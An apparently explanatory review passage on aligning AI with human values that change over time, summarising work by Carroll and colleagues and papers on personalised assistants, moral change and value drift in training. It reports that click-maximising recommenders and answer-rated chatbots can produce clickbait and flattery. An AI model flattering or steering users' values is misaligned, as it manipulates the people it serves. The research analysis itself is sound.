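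Carroll and colleagues compare common training methods with the objectives they study. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time resembles real-time scoring, since users click according to their state at that moment. Developers often train language models on people's judgments of finished answers, which resembles final scoring and may reward flattery. Fitting a model of someone's preferences once and then optimising for it resembles initial scoring. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions. Researchers have documented clickbait and flattering chatbots, which fits the analysis but doesn't show that the systems planned to change anyone's values.

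*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes personalised assistants as aiming to satisfy the user's currently inferred preferences. This is current-value scoring. How much it holds a user to old values probably depends on how often the assistant updates its inference and how much its own behaviour has shaped the evidence it infers from.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies how people's moral judgments shift over time and criticises alignment methods for relying on a single snapshot of them. It cites simulations in which a fixed model of people's preferences led to misaligned behaviour once those preferences changed.

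*Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how the values that language models express change during training. The models acquired these values mainly when developers trained them on example answers. Later training on people's preferences between pairs of answers changed the values little, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mostly in style, such as tone and length, and seldom in the values they express. So a model's expressed values can stay the same because the training data gives little pressure to change them, even if the model does nothing to protect its goal.
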